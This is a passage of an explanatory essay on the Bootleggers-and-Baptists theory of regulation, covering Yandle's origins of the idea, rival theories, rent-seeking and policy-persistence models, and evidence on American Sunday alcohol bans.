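# Bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions behind safety regulation

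## The model: moral advocates and firms that want the same rule

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is economists' shorthand for a pattern in which people who want a regulation on moral grounds and people who stand to profit from it push for the same law. The American economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983, drawing on laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for those laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to close one day a week.

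Both words are now used figuratively. A bootlegger is anyone who backs a rule and gains money from it, not necessarily a lawbreaker, and a Baptist is anyone, of any religion, who backs it for moral or public-interest reasons. The two form a coalition if they press for the same rule, even if they have never spoken.

Yandle grew up in Georgia, where people commonly talked about bootleggers in the woods who supported the churches' campaigns against legal alcohol sales, as his former colleague Richard McKenzie recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020). The theory came out of a government job. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, describes how he joined the president's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review rules that other federal agencies had proposed. By then he had a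 long list of regulations he considered absurdly expensive. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well for much less money. He assumed such rules were mistakes and that regulators needed a few lessons in supply and demand.

Many of the regulators turned out to know quite a bit of economics. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he and his colleagues would succeed in getting rid of a few. He writes that he went back to his university in considerable confusion.

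Yandle dropped the assumption that regulators were trying to minimize costs to society. He supposed that, like most people, they were trying to limit their own burdens, which include mistakes, enforcement, and annoyed legislators whose districts contain the affected plants. A simple uniform rule reduces the first two, even when it wastes money everywhere else. He then asked what industry and labor wanted from regulators, and concluded that they wanted protection from competition, new technology, and losses that threaten profits and jobs. A carefully drafted rule can provide that while the public sees only the stated purpose.

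### What each side supplies

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) generalized the idea, claiming that "durable" social regulation arises when two distinctly different groups both demand it. Social regulation covers matters such as health, safety and the environment, as opposed to direct controls on prices and market entry. Such rules last in part because having two groups of supporters makes them hard to repeal.

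The Baptists supply the public argument. A moonshiner who asked a legislature to close the bars so that he could sell more moonshine would fail. Moneyed interests can perhaps plead their own case behind closed doors, as the Cato Institute's *Not So Unlikely Coalitions* allows, but somebody else has to make the moral argument for the law. This is because voters insist on hearing that government is doing the right thing, as the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) explains, even though each of them loses too little from any one rule to make studying it worthwhile, a condition economists call rational ignorance. In their 2014 book, Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, maintain that even a weak argument is enough if it makes a credible appeal to sympathy, because few people will examine it closely.

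Baptists also watch for violations once the law is in force. A bootlegger can hardly call the sheriff about a tavern that sells alcohol on Sunday, but members of the congregation can, and they will do it without pay.

Bootleggers supply money and quiet lobbying. In Yandle's words, they "grease the political machinery with some of their expected proceeds". Economists call these proceeds a rent, which here means income above what a firm would earn in open competition, made possible by a rule that limits its rivals. It makes sense for bootleggers to spend no more than the rent they expect.

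Politicians can then please both groups with a single vote, publicly praising the Baptists' values and accepting the bootleggers' contributions. Regulators are also content, because one visit is enough to check whether a bar is closed on Sunday.

This account leaves out how the parties come to act together. Simmons, Yonk and Thomas (2011), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and political entrepreneurs*, think the preacher and the moonshiners are more likely to deal separately with a "political entrepreneur" than to meet and plan a Sunday ban together. Such an entrepreneur notices chances, missed by others, to bring about a political result. This may be an elected politician, who gains contributions, credit and votes. It may also be an appointed official looking for status, or a lobbyist or consultant. Simmons, Yonk and Thomas say political scientists and economists tend to treat politicians merely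 as brokers between groups that already exist and know what they want. An entrepreneur also sets the agenda, builds the coalition, and sometimes exploits Baptists or bootleggers who have not understood what they are joining.

The addition is plausible and answers the most common puzzle about the model, but it also makes the model somewhat less predictive. If a skilled politician can assemble the coalition, whether a rule appears depends on who holds office as well as on whether the two groups are willing.

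### Where the model stands among theories of regulation

For much of the twentieth century, scholars explained regulation as government's attempt to correct market failures in the public interest. The more cynical theory of regulatory capture followed, which holds that a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to oversee. Yandle objects that this theory predicts poorly, because many groups would like to capture an agency and the theory gives no way of telling which will succeed.

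In his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", George Stigler started from the government's power to coerce, which no private firm has, and reasoned that well-organized groups would compete to have that power used in their favor. Small groups with a lot at stake tend to win, and the cost falls on a large public whose members each lose little. The theory helped explain some odd facts, according to a 2021 essay in ProMarket. For example, flights between American states, where a federal board decided which airline could fly which route, cost much more per passenger-mile than flights within a single state, which the board did not control.

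Stigler's best-known claim is that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" and that regulators run it mainly for industry's benefit. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* (2021), thinks this is an overclaim. Stigler wrote of "the industry" as if its firms all wanted the same thing, and he offered what he called a "modicum" of evidence. Events also soon went against his claim. Congress and the agencies dismantled much of the protective regulation of trucking, airlines and telecommunications within about a decade, and during the 1970s the United States adopted many consumer and environmental laws that few industries had asked for.

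In his 1976 extension of the theory, Sam Peltzman argued that no single group gets everything it wants, because officials who depend on votes must balance the demands on them and so serve at least part of the public interest. Yandle called his own contribution a "footnote" to Stigler and Peltzman, who had explained why organized interests win favors from government. He added an explanation of how public-interest arguments help them do so, and why "it takes both" a moral appeal and campaign contributions.

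That last claim is the boldest part of the model and the easiest to attack. Smith and Yandle compare a moral appeal that has no hidden financial beneficiary to a sailboat without a breeze. Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, offers a counterexample in laws against price gouging, which forbid sellers to charge very high prices after a disaster. Local merchants could be the bootleggers, since they might be glad to keep outside sellers away, but the same laws hold down their own prices. A simpler explanation, which requires no organized group of either kind, is that voters detest price gougers and politicians know it.

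The 2008 bank rescue is an exception on the other side, which Smith and Yandle describe as the work of a bootlegger without a Baptist. It was a one-off measure rather than a lasting rule, so it is only weak evidence against the model. Price-gouging laws are lasting rules, and they look to me like a real counterexample.

Price-gouging laws are standing rules, which makes Lee's case the more serious of the two.

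A defender could always reply that the bootlegger is there but out of sight. Smith came close to this in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), remarking that when "we can't see the bootlegger, it doesn't mean they're not there". This is sensible advice to a researcher, but as a rule of evidence it would protect the model from every possible counterexample. McKenzie remembers colleagues at Clemson University, where Yandle taught, asking over coffee what was wrong with the argument, since it seemed "too neat and settled". For the model to be worth testing, someone has to name the firms that gained, show that they gained because of the rule and that they backed it, and be ready to report that the search has sometimes failed.

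The last of these conditions matters because firms often come to support regulation late. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), industries fought consumer protection in the Progressive Era, New Deal labor laws and the new social regulation of the 1970s, and only afterwards took a prominent part in what the new agencies did. A firm that profits from a rule today may have lobbied against it at the start, so its profit is much stronger evidence that it will defend the rule now than that it helped bring it in.

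### Four ways of pressing for the same rule

Yandle and Smith's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2014) distinguishes four kinds of interaction, ranging roughly from no contact to open organization by the government.

In the covert kind of coalition, bootleggers pose as Baptists and make the moral argument themselves. Brian Sloboda, in a 2017 review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of an industry that wants less foreign competition and asks for import restrictions on the grounds that they protect consumers from shoddy goods.

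Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses* uses "non-cooperative" for coalitions in which real Baptists and real bootleggers pursue the same end without working together, as in the Sunday story. Sloboda instead uses the term for a split inside one of the groups that leads one faction to side with the other group. Firms with a new technology, for example, might join campaigners in attacking the harm done by firms with an old one. The two readings are compatible, but Sloboda's makes it clearer than the Sunday story does that an industry seldom has a single interest in a rule.

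Actual cooperation begins when bootleggers directly support Baptist groups. Art Carden, in a review for the Independent Institute, cites Walmart's part in the debate over the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. Walmart donated a large sum to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and signed a joint letter with that group and a service workers' union. The law stood to raise costs for Walmart's competitors.

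The fourth kind is the coordinated coalition, which political leaders build themselves. Sloboda's example is President Clinton, who brought the housing industry together with campaigners for home ownership to press for looser lending standards.

The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. Sloboda classifies the Affordable Care Act as cooperation, while Carolina Journal treats it as the leading case of coordination, because President Obama kept reshaping the bill to win over the health industry even as he publicly criticized it. A coalition can evidently change form as a bill advances. Smith thought in 2014 that these unlikely allies were generally moving toward more contact and increasingly "recognizing one another".

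### Why bootleggers read the fine print

Baptists usually care about a principle, and bootleggers about how the law applies it. The Sunday laws show the difference. A Baptist might gladly support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but no bootlegger would, because he would lose customers. Bootleggers want the law to limit only legal sales.

Yandle found the same preference throughout environmental law. A legislature that wants less pollution from factories could tax emissions, set a limit and let each firm meet it in the cheapest way it can find (a performance standard), or require a particular piece of equipment (a specification standard). Yandle observes that hardly anyone lobbies for a tax on themselves. Established firms have reason to prefer a specification standard, because a firm that already uses the required equipment has nothing more to buy, and one that holds the patent on it gains a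 captive market.

For example, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader pressed for tire-pressure monitors for decades on safety grounds. Manufacturers could already sell the devices to drivers who wanted them, but a 2000 U.S. law making them standard equipment meant far larger sales. Sean Mulholland describes this case in the volume that Boudreaux and Meiners edited. Producers' interest in product specifications is much older. According to Yandle, London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to match the London dimensions.

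Another detail to look for is grandfathering, which exempts existing products or plants from a rule that new ones must meet. Legislators often justify it as fairness to owners who built under the old law, but it also favors established firms by making it more expensive to enter the market than to stay in it. Permits can also protect established firms. A company with an approved insecticide benefits when environmental groups oppose easier approval for substitutes, some of which, Yandle points out, are less risky than the product they would replace. He makes the same point about drug companies with approved medicines and the consumer groups that defend a cautious approval process.

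Sometimes a limit on output is enough to raise a firm's profits. In the early 1990s, courts and agencies put millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest off limits to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but competitors who relied on federal land lost access to more than five million, and the price of lumber soared. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter profit in 1992 was $86.6 million, up 81 percent on the year before. Yandle takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal, whose reporter called the profits "owl-driven" and noted that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on other owners' land. The logging restrictions almost certainly increased Weyerhaeuser's profits, but one quarter's earnings can't show how much of the rise came from them and how much from demand for lumber.

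### Raising rivals' costs

The rule burdened Weyerhaeuser, but the company still gained because it burdened competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It explains how a firm can sincerely complain about the expense of a regulation and still be better off with it.

Suppose a new safety rule requires every firm in a market to spend $10 million a year on testing and paperwork, regardless of how much it sells. The rule would cost $1 per unit for a firm that sells 10 million units a year and $20 per unit for a firm that sells 500,000.

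At first, each firm is $10 million poorer. A fixed cost does not change the expense of making one more unit, so the price need not rise right away. It rises later, when small firms close or when the $10 million deters people from starting new ones. If sales hold steady, the large firm gains overall once the price has risen by more than $1, while the small firm needs a rise of more than $20. If the price rises by $3, the large firm collects an extra $30 million and is $20 million better off after the $10 million cost. The small firm, if it is still in business, collects an extra $1.5 million and is $8.5 million worse off.

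| Price rise per unit | Firm selling 10 million units | Firm selling 500,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | loses $5 million | loses $9.75 million |
| $3 | gains $20 million | loses $8.5 million |
| $20 | gains $190 million | breaks even |

In the first row, the price rises by only 50 cents and the rule hurts the large firm as well, so its managers have good reason to oppose it even though their rival suffers more. A lighter burden than its rival's is therefore not enough to make a firm a bootlegger. The firm must also expect higher prices or some of its rivals' customers. If the rule instead charged $1 on every unit sold, the large firm would have no advantage from its size, because the cost per unit would be the same at both firms.

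Lee sees the pattern in American banking after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened regulation following the financial crisis. He writes that compliance is a heavier burden for small banks than for large ones, and that the large ones have been taking the small ones over. The ProMarket essay suggests that the same motive may explain why Amazon and other big companies have supported a higher minimum wage. That is a conjecture, and a company that already pays more than the minimum could have other reasons, such as its reputation.

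### Sincerity, secrecy and merit

The model does not require a conspiracy, though people new to it often hear an accusation of one. Carden reports that Smith and Yandle do not imagine actual Baptists and actual bootleggers working together, and Lee describes the alliances as often implicit. Smith called the original Baptists "kind of oblivious" to the profits they were making possible, and the argument holds even if every one of them was sincere. The bootleggers can be sincere too. An executive can believe that a rule protects the public and also know that it will help the company, and an outsider can seldom tell which thought came first.

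The model also doesn't show that a rule is bad. Yandle, Smith and most of those who have taken up their work are critics of regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Yandle and Smith's book, and in the interview Smith spoke of "the bad work Baptists are doing" in creating openings for favoritism. Their criticism depends on a further claim, that these coalitions cost society more than their rules are worth because firms put money and talent into winning favors instead of making things. That may be true of many rules, but it has to be shown for each one by comparing what the rule costs with the harm it prevents.

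The case that a rule prevents harm doesn't depend on who profits from it. Weyerhaeuser's earnings have no bearing on whether spotted owls needed the forest, and a bootlegger's Sunday sales don't show whether closing the bars reduced drinking. Such profits do justify suspicion about how the rule was drafted. If a tax or a performance standard would have protected the public equally well, but the law instead prescribes one firm's equipment or exempts every existing plant, the most likely explanation is that someone other than the Baptists influenced the text.

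## Why a rule might outlive the reasons for it

Yandle's model makes two separate claims: that a coalition of moral advocates and profiting firms helps a rule to pass, and that the coalition then keeps the rule in force. Yandle made the second claim as early as 1983, when he wrote that full-scale deregulation would seldom happen while "the Baptists and the bootleggers vote together". In 1999 he summed up the second claim in the word "durable".

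Evidence that these coalitions help pass laws doesn't show that they help keep them. A legislature passes a law once, often while the subject is in the news. To keep it, its supporters have to defeat or prevent every later attempt at repeal, including attempts made after the original reasons for the law have weakened. Why they can do that needs a separate explanation.

### Paying the advocates

Getting a rule passed is the simpler matter, because firms have money to trade for advocates' credibility. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, found that a rent-seeking firm does best to subsidize the advocates' lobbying, except under a particular set of conditions. The payments also create what he calls a "moral smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell the firm's lobbying from the advocates'.

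An invented example shows why the subsidy is profitable. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to a firm, and its opponents have spent 25 on fighting it. If the firm buys E units of lobbying effort at a price of 1 each, its chance of winning is E/(E + 25), and its expected gain after costs is 100E/(E + 25) − E. The firm should keep buying until one more unit adds only 1 to its expected winnings, which happens when 2,500/(E + 25)² = 1. That gives E = 25, a 0.50 chance of winning and an expected gain of 25.

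If the firm works through advocates, their volunteers and good name halve the price of effort. The condition becomes 2,500/(E + 25)² = 0.5, and the firm buys about 45.7 units of effort. It spends about 22.9, wins with probability 0.65 and expects to gain about 41.8. The advocates' help is therefore worth almost 17 to the firm after lobbying costs. Someone who measured rent-seeking by the firm's spending would think it had fallen slightly, although the effort behind the rule had nearly doubled.

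Holding the opponents' spending at 25 makes the arithmetic easier and changes little. If they also had 100 at stake and could adjust, they would cut their spending to about 22.2, and the firm's chance would rise to two in three. The assumption of a halved price matters more. It holds only while the public trusts the advocates, and a newspaper story about who funds them could reverse it.

Firms do seem to make payments of this kind. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched public comments on proposed U.S. federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from large companies' charitable foundations. In the year after a grant, the nonprofit that received it was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. Its comments were also closer in content to the donor's than other nonprofits' were. When a recent grantee had commented alongside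 the firm, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the firm's own comments.

A firm may simply be funding groups that already agree with it. Bertrand and colleagues think this would require very precise targeting, because the comments of a given firm and nonprofit are most alike just after a grant. They add that a regulator who doesn't know about the money will mistake even a sincere comment for independent support.

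An earlier study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to about 35 percent of what companies spend on federal lobbying. However, many of the examples in *Hall of Mirrors* concern firms that were fighting regulation, such as soda makers resisting limits on sugary drinks. So there is good evidence that firms pay for respectable voices, but weaker evidence that they do it to bring rules about.

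Lorenz (2020), cited by Bertrand and colleagues, studied bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and found that committees were more likely to consider those whose lobbying coalitions had diverse interests. A coalition's size and campaign contributions made no such difference. This fits Yandle's idea that unlike allies help each other, but a bill with broad appeal would attract unlike allies anyway, and committee consideration is only an early step in passing a law.

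### The price of a permit

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1975) offered a reason why rules are so hard to repeal. Many government programs appear to exist to benefit a particular industry, yet the people in that industry do no better than anyone else. Tullock argued that these programs did enrich some people at first, but the price of entering the industry then rose to absorb the gain.

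Suppose a government limits the number of firms in a market by issuing permits, and each permit brings its owner an extra $10 million a year. An investor who can get 5 percent elsewhere, and who expects the limit to last forever, will pay $10 million ÷ 0.05, or $200 million, for a permit. Whoever received it free from the government has made $200 million. The buyer makes $10 million a year on $200 million, which is the ordinary 5 percent return.

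If the legislature then abolishes the permits, the buyer loses $200 million and the original holder loses nothing. The buyer will fight repeal as hard as any bootlegger, even though it never earned an unusual profit, so a historian who looked for bootleggers only among highly profitable firms would miss this one. The buyer can also argue sincerely that repeal would be unfair, which gives the rule a new moral defense unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent.

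Taxi licenses are the usual example. John Kay's *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004) argues that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs because doing so would wipe out owner-drivers' savings. Kay thought phasing the limits out slowly would not help much, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Kay overstated the harm done by such licensing in calling it irreversible. Sutter's *Unintended consequences of Uber* recounts that the price of a New York license had reached $1.2 million before ride-hailing apps drove license prices down in many cities.

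Buyers may also allow for the chance of repeal in the price they pay. Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated* compares a New York taxi license to a fairly priced lottery ticket, because the price already reflected the chance of deregulation. In the permit example, if buyers thought there was a 5 percent chance at the end of each year that the permits would be abolished, they would pay only $100 million and earn 10 percent a year while the permits lasted, as payment for the risk. This considerably weakens their claim to compensation, but it weakens their motive for lobbying much less, since repeal would still cost them $100 million.

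Politicians may also benefit from the trap. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, connects it with collecting money from firms by threatening to take something from them. An official who can credibly threaten repeal has a reason to keep the permits but leave their future uncertain.

Tullock had little to suggest beyond not setting such traps. *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (AdamSmithWorks, 2023) points out that Smith had thought about the same difficulty two centuries earlier. Smith was more hopeful. He wanted governments to remove tariffs slowly and after long warning, in fairness to manufacturers who could not easily put their buildings and tools to other uses.

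The trap depends on an asset whose price reflects the rule, such as a permit, a plant that the rule exempts, or shares in a protected company. A duty that any competitor can meet at the same cost creates no such asset, so repealing it would not reduce anyone's savings.

### Investments made because of a rule

Tullock's account doesn't make clear why a rule should be easier to defend than to obtain. The permit owner stands to lose $200 million from repeal, but before the permit system existed, a firm stood to gain the same amount from creating it.

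Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, object to the usual view that interest groups keep old policies alive. If farmers are organized well enough to keep their subsidies, they would presumably be organized well enough to obtain them now if the subsidies had never existed. The earlier decision to introduce the subsidies would then not explain why they exist today. One could reply that people fight harder against a loss than for an equal gain, which Coate and Morris accept is sometimes plausible. But it is hard to know in advance what people will regard as theirs to lose, so Coate and Morris looked for a mechanism that doesn't rely on this.

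A policy can last because firms invest in response to it. When a policy makes an activity more profitable, firms spend money to move into it. They can't get that money back, and leaving would cost them more. The policy is then worth more to them than it was before they moved, so they will pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it. An official who would refuse to introduce the policy today may therefore agree to continue it.

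Coate and Morris put this into a model with one firm, two periods and two sectors, A and B. The numbers below are invented to fit their assumptions, in millions of dollars:

- The firm earns 10 per period in sector A. In sector B it earns 16 with the rule and 4 without it.
- Moving between the sectors costs 4 each time.
- The rule costs the public 18 in any period when the firm is in B.
- In the first period only, having the firm in B prevents harm worth 26 to the public.

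In the first period, advocates win a rule that prevents more harm than it costs. By the second period the harm is gone, and an official must decide whether to keep the rule. The official cares about both total wealth and political contributions, and values a dollar of contributions as much as $1.50 of total wealth. Total wealth is the firm's profits plus the public's gains and losses.

| At the start of the second period | Firm is in A | Firm is in B |
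|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the rule | 12 | 16 |
| Firm's profit without the rule | 10 | 6 |
| Most the firm would pay for the rule | 2 | 10 |
| Total wealth the rule would destroy | 16 | 8 |
| Least the official would accept | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Result | no rule | rule continues |

A firm in A would have to pay 4 to move to B and benefit from the rule, so it would gain only 2. A firm in B has already paid to move and would have to pay again to leave. The official also asks less of the firm in B, because ending the rule would now waste another 4 on moving back.

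The firm can work this out at the beginning. If the rule passes in the first period, moving to B earns it 12 in that period and 16 in the next, less a contribution of 5.3, for a total of about 22.7. Staying in A would earn 20, so it moves. If the rule does not pass, the firm stays in A, and nobody will pay enough to introduce the rule later. The first-period decision therefore determines the second, even though the case for the rule in the second period is the same either way. Total wealth across both periods is 18 with the rule and 20 without it, so the rule leaves the public worse off overall even though its advocates were right about the first period.

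The rule persists because moving is costly. If moving were free, the firm would pay up to 6 for the rule wherever it was, the official would ask for 8, and the rule would lapse. Coate and Morris therefore expect policies to last longest where firms have sunk the most money into them, which researchers can test.

The same mechanism can end a rule, even if the government suspends it only briefly. If the firm is in B and the government suspends the rule for the first period, the firm does better by moving to A, and afterwards it won't pay enough to bring the rule back. Coate and Morris use this to explain how lenders such as the World Bank might permanently change a country's policy by attaching temporary conditions to a loan.

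Their result depends on several assumptions, which they mostly point out themselves:

- Citizens don't lobby. If they did, they could outbid the firm.
- Voters can't respond to the first period by electing an official who is harder to influence.
- The official cares about both contributions and public wealth. In the example, for a firm that starts in A, the rule persists only if a dollar of contributions counts for between $1 and $8 of total wealth. At a lower weight the firm would not risk moving, and at a higher one the official would sell it the rule in the second period regardless of history.
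- The firm acts alone. Where many firms benefit, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the rule may lapse for lack of contributions.

The persistence of rules can also keep useful temporary ones from passing, because an official who expects a measure to become permanent may refuse it even when everyone would gain from having it for a while. Coate and Morris call this a political failure.

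Advocates are needed at the start, when somebody has to make the case for the rule, but in the second period the firm defends it alone. Tullock's permit owners can also manage without advocates. This fits poorly with Yandle's view that "it takes both", at least for rules already on the books. Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* is closer to these models, holding that if one group must act alone, the bootleggers are more likely to succeed. Advocates may still matter later, because a firm that openly defends a useless rule invites attention, but neither Tullock's argument nor Coate and Morris's requires them.

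### Rules that last without a defender

Many laws stay in force simply because nobody gets around to repealing them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Close votes are useful because the policies that pass and those that fail are otherwise much alike. Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, against just under 40 percent of the narrow losers.

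Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that interest fades after the vote. The data showed no sign that policies built up their own support over time. Coate and Morris's mechanism implies roughly that they would, so this is a serious point against it as a general account of why laws last. The mechanism may still be right about rules that induce an industry to build plants or buy permits, since a sample covering every kind of ballot measure could hide an effect confined to a few kinds.

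Regulators can also have legitimate reasons to leave a rule alone. Zhao (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, considers an agency that is unsure how much damage a pollutant does and knows that any change to its policy will be hard to undo. The agency does best to make smaller changes than the current evidence seems to call for, and the more uncertain it is, the closer it should stay to the existing standard. An outsider could easily mistake this caution for regulatory capture.

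A rule's survival is weak evidence that a coalition protected it, because a law still in force decades after the case for it collapsed may have had no defenders at all. A repeal attempt that firms with money at stake worked to defeat would support Yandle's account. The account would be weakened if a rule survived untouched when no firms had money at stake, or if legislators easily repealed a rule over the objections of firms that had invested heavily in it.

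### What upsets the arrangement

Yandle's 1983 article describes regulation as the product of a market in which some groups want rules and officials supply them. The market settles into an equilibrium that lasts until something outside disturbs it. Yandle asks the reader to imagine being a "regulatory czar" who hopes to abolish a long list of unjustifiable rules. The czar's best prospect is to cut paperwork, because that saves money for both regulators and regulated firms and leaves the underlying bargain in place. Larger reforms have to wait for a change in what people want from regulation or in how officials provide it.

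The first demand-side change he lists is in technology. A rule can protect a firm's technology until that technology is obsolete, after which the rule holds the firm back. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had helped invent new kinds of communication that regulation barred it from selling, and these came to offer more profit than the protected business.

Population shifts can have a similar effect, since a protected pattern of production may become too expensive once customers have moved away. Changes in the cost of labor, materials or fuel can too. Regulation had left American truckers with roundabout routes and empty return trips, and higher energy prices made both much more expensive. The remaining factor on Yandle's list is new information, such as press reports or research that leads voters to realize that a rule costs them more than it gives them.

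Yandle lists changes in agencies and legislatures on the supply side. An agency's behavior depends on how it is organized, how it votes, whether other agencies compete for its jurisdiction, and whether its lawyers can advance their careers by bringing cases. He cites research by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, who found that the Federal Trade Commission's conduct changed with the political makeup of the congressional committees overseeing it. He also gives some credit to individuals, such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board that regulated airlines. He expects reform to come most easily when the institutions involved are already changing for other reasons.

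Most of the demand-side items change what the bootleggers want. This fits Tullock's trap rather well, because a technology that makes a permit worthless also removes the owner's reason to defend it. A weaker case for the rule could matter directly only through new information, and even there Yandle is thinking of voters who notice their costs. He doesn't consider what happens when the Baptists themselves conclude that the rule no longer does any good.

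The list is also long enough to fit almost any repeal after the fact, since some technology or committee has nearly always changed in the meantime. To explain a repeal with it, one has to show that the change came before the repeal and altered what a particular group stood to gain.

### Five questions for each case

Testing the model on actual laws means answering the same questions about each law, and answering each question separately, so that researchers don't treat a large profit as evidence of lobbying when there is no record of it.

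1. Who were the Baptists? The answer should name people or groups that argued publicly for the rule on moral or public-interest grounds, and say whether the firms that gained were paying them.
2. Who were the bootleggers, and is their lobbying documented? A firm that profited from a rule but did nothing to obtain or defend it is only a lucky bystander.
3. What did the details of the rule give them? Exemptions for existing plants, required equipment, limits on output and saleable permits are all worth money to particular firms, and they show who had something to lose from repeal.
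4. Did the case for the rule weaken? This calls for evidence about the harm itself, such as new research, a safer substitute or a result that fell short of what advocates had promised. If the case stayed strong, the rule's survival needs no special explanation.
5. What then happened? Legislators may have kept the rule, loosened it or repealed it, and it matters who fought on each side, and whether the firms or the advocates gave up first.

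## Sunday alcohol bans and their repeal

Most American states that once banned Sunday alcohol sales have dropped the ban. Researchers can therefore use the laws that gave Yandle's model its name to test his claims about how such rules pass and why they last.

Americans call Sunday restrictions "blue laws". They began as a way to enforce the Sabbath, and the early ones covered most work and trade, not only alcohol. Religious pressure alone didn't always succeed. Alberts (2018) describes how campaigners sent more than 900 petitions between 1828 and 1831 asking Congress and the Post Office to stop delivering mail on Sundays, but failed. Many towns did end Sunday delivery in the 1850s and 1860s, but by then businesses also had the railroad and the telegraph, so the change did them little harm.

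Indiana restricted Sunday alcohol sales from 1816, the year it became a state, and its legislature adjusted the alcohol laws in nearly every session until 1979. Alberts finds that the strictness of those laws followed politics rather than church attendance or religious zeal.

By the middle of the twentieth century, a purely religious justification made a Sunday law legally vulnerable, because the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), department store employees fined for selling ordinary goods on a Sunday argued that the state's closing law did this. The Supreme Court upheld the law 8–1. Chief Justice Earl Warren accepted that Sunday laws had religious origins but reasoned that they now gave everyone the same day of rest, which a state may want for secular reasons. A law whose purpose was to aid religion could still be unconstitutional.

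Defenders of Sunday alcohol bans have relied heavily on secular arguments. When North Carolina legislators considered letting the state's liquor stores open on Sundays, Rev. Mark Creech of the Christian Action League wrote to oppose the bill. His letter, which Beaufort County Now quotes, mentions religious observance but also cites family time, health, crime and drunk driving. An essay in The Christian Post, however, argues that states kept the bans mainly out of respect for the churches.

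### Do the bans save lives?

The best-known evidence for the secular case for Sunday bans comes from New Mexico, which lifted its ban on Sunday sales of packaged alcohol in 1995. HealthDay's *Sunday Blue Laws Limit Alcohol-Related Crashes, Deaths* reported in 2006 on a study that attributed 543 additional alcohol-related crashes and 42 additional deaths over five years to the change.

Studies covering more states have mostly not found the same effect. *The Effect of Sunday Sales of Alcohol on Highway Crash Fatalities* (Stehr 2010) examined 14 states that relaxed or repealed their bans between 1995 and 2008, using federal records of fatal crashes in the lower 48 states. Crash deaths rose after repeal only in New Mexico. Stehr's explanation is that repeal increased drinking more there than elsewhere, that New Mexicans drive more, and that alcohol was already involved in a larger share of the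 state's fatal crashes.

Lovenheim and Steefel (2011), in *Do blue laws save lives?*, compared fatal vehicle accidents before and after 15 states repealed their bans, using records of all such accidents in the United States from 1990 to 2009. They found that the bans had at most a small effect on the rate of fatal accidents. Yu and Kaffine, in *Blue Laws, DUIs and Alcohol-Related Accidents*, looked for a sudden change in alcohol-related accidents and traffic citations on July 1, 2008, when Colorado's repeal took effect, and found none.

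A review of 14 studies by Middleton and colleagues (2010) reached the opposite conclusion. According to a summary by Public Health Law Research, it found sufficient evidence that Sunday sales increase both drinking and crashes. Stehr objects that the earlier research looked at single places, was out of date, or failed to separate the effect of repeal from other changes in road safety. The studies of many states are more convincing on fatal crashes, but they don't settle whether the bans improve health. Crashes are only one of alcohol's harms, and Stehr himself starts from a large body of evidence that people drink more when alcohol is easier to get.

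Supporters of the bans may also have had a better secular argument than the one about crashes. Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom studied the repeal of general Sunday closing laws and found that it reduced religious participation and increased "deaths of despair" (deaths from suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease). Those laws closed shops of all kinds, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to a ban on selling beer.

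### Did illegal sellers support the bans?

Moonshiners almost certainly sold more on days when the bars were closed, but it is much harder to establish whether they helped bring about the closures. Daniel Okrent's history of Prohibition, the national alcohol ban of 1920 to 1933, describes Baptist and Methodist clergymen and the criminals who broke the law as "implicit allies". But Okrent concedes, in a passage quoted in a Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter on alcohol regulation, that it is "not easy to prove" that gangsters, corrupt police and speakeasy owners gave money to politicians who favored the ban. Researchers are unlikely to find records of such payments.

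Bootlegging during Prohibition was a nationwide business, and the federal government investigated its famous criminals at length. If their political payments are hard to document, those of a rural moonshiner who liked the local Sunday law will be even harder to document. Yandle's version rests on what people in Georgia used to say. Unless better records turn up, it is best read as a parable about how interests can coincide, not as a finding about who lobbied for Sunday laws.

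### Why a shop would want to close

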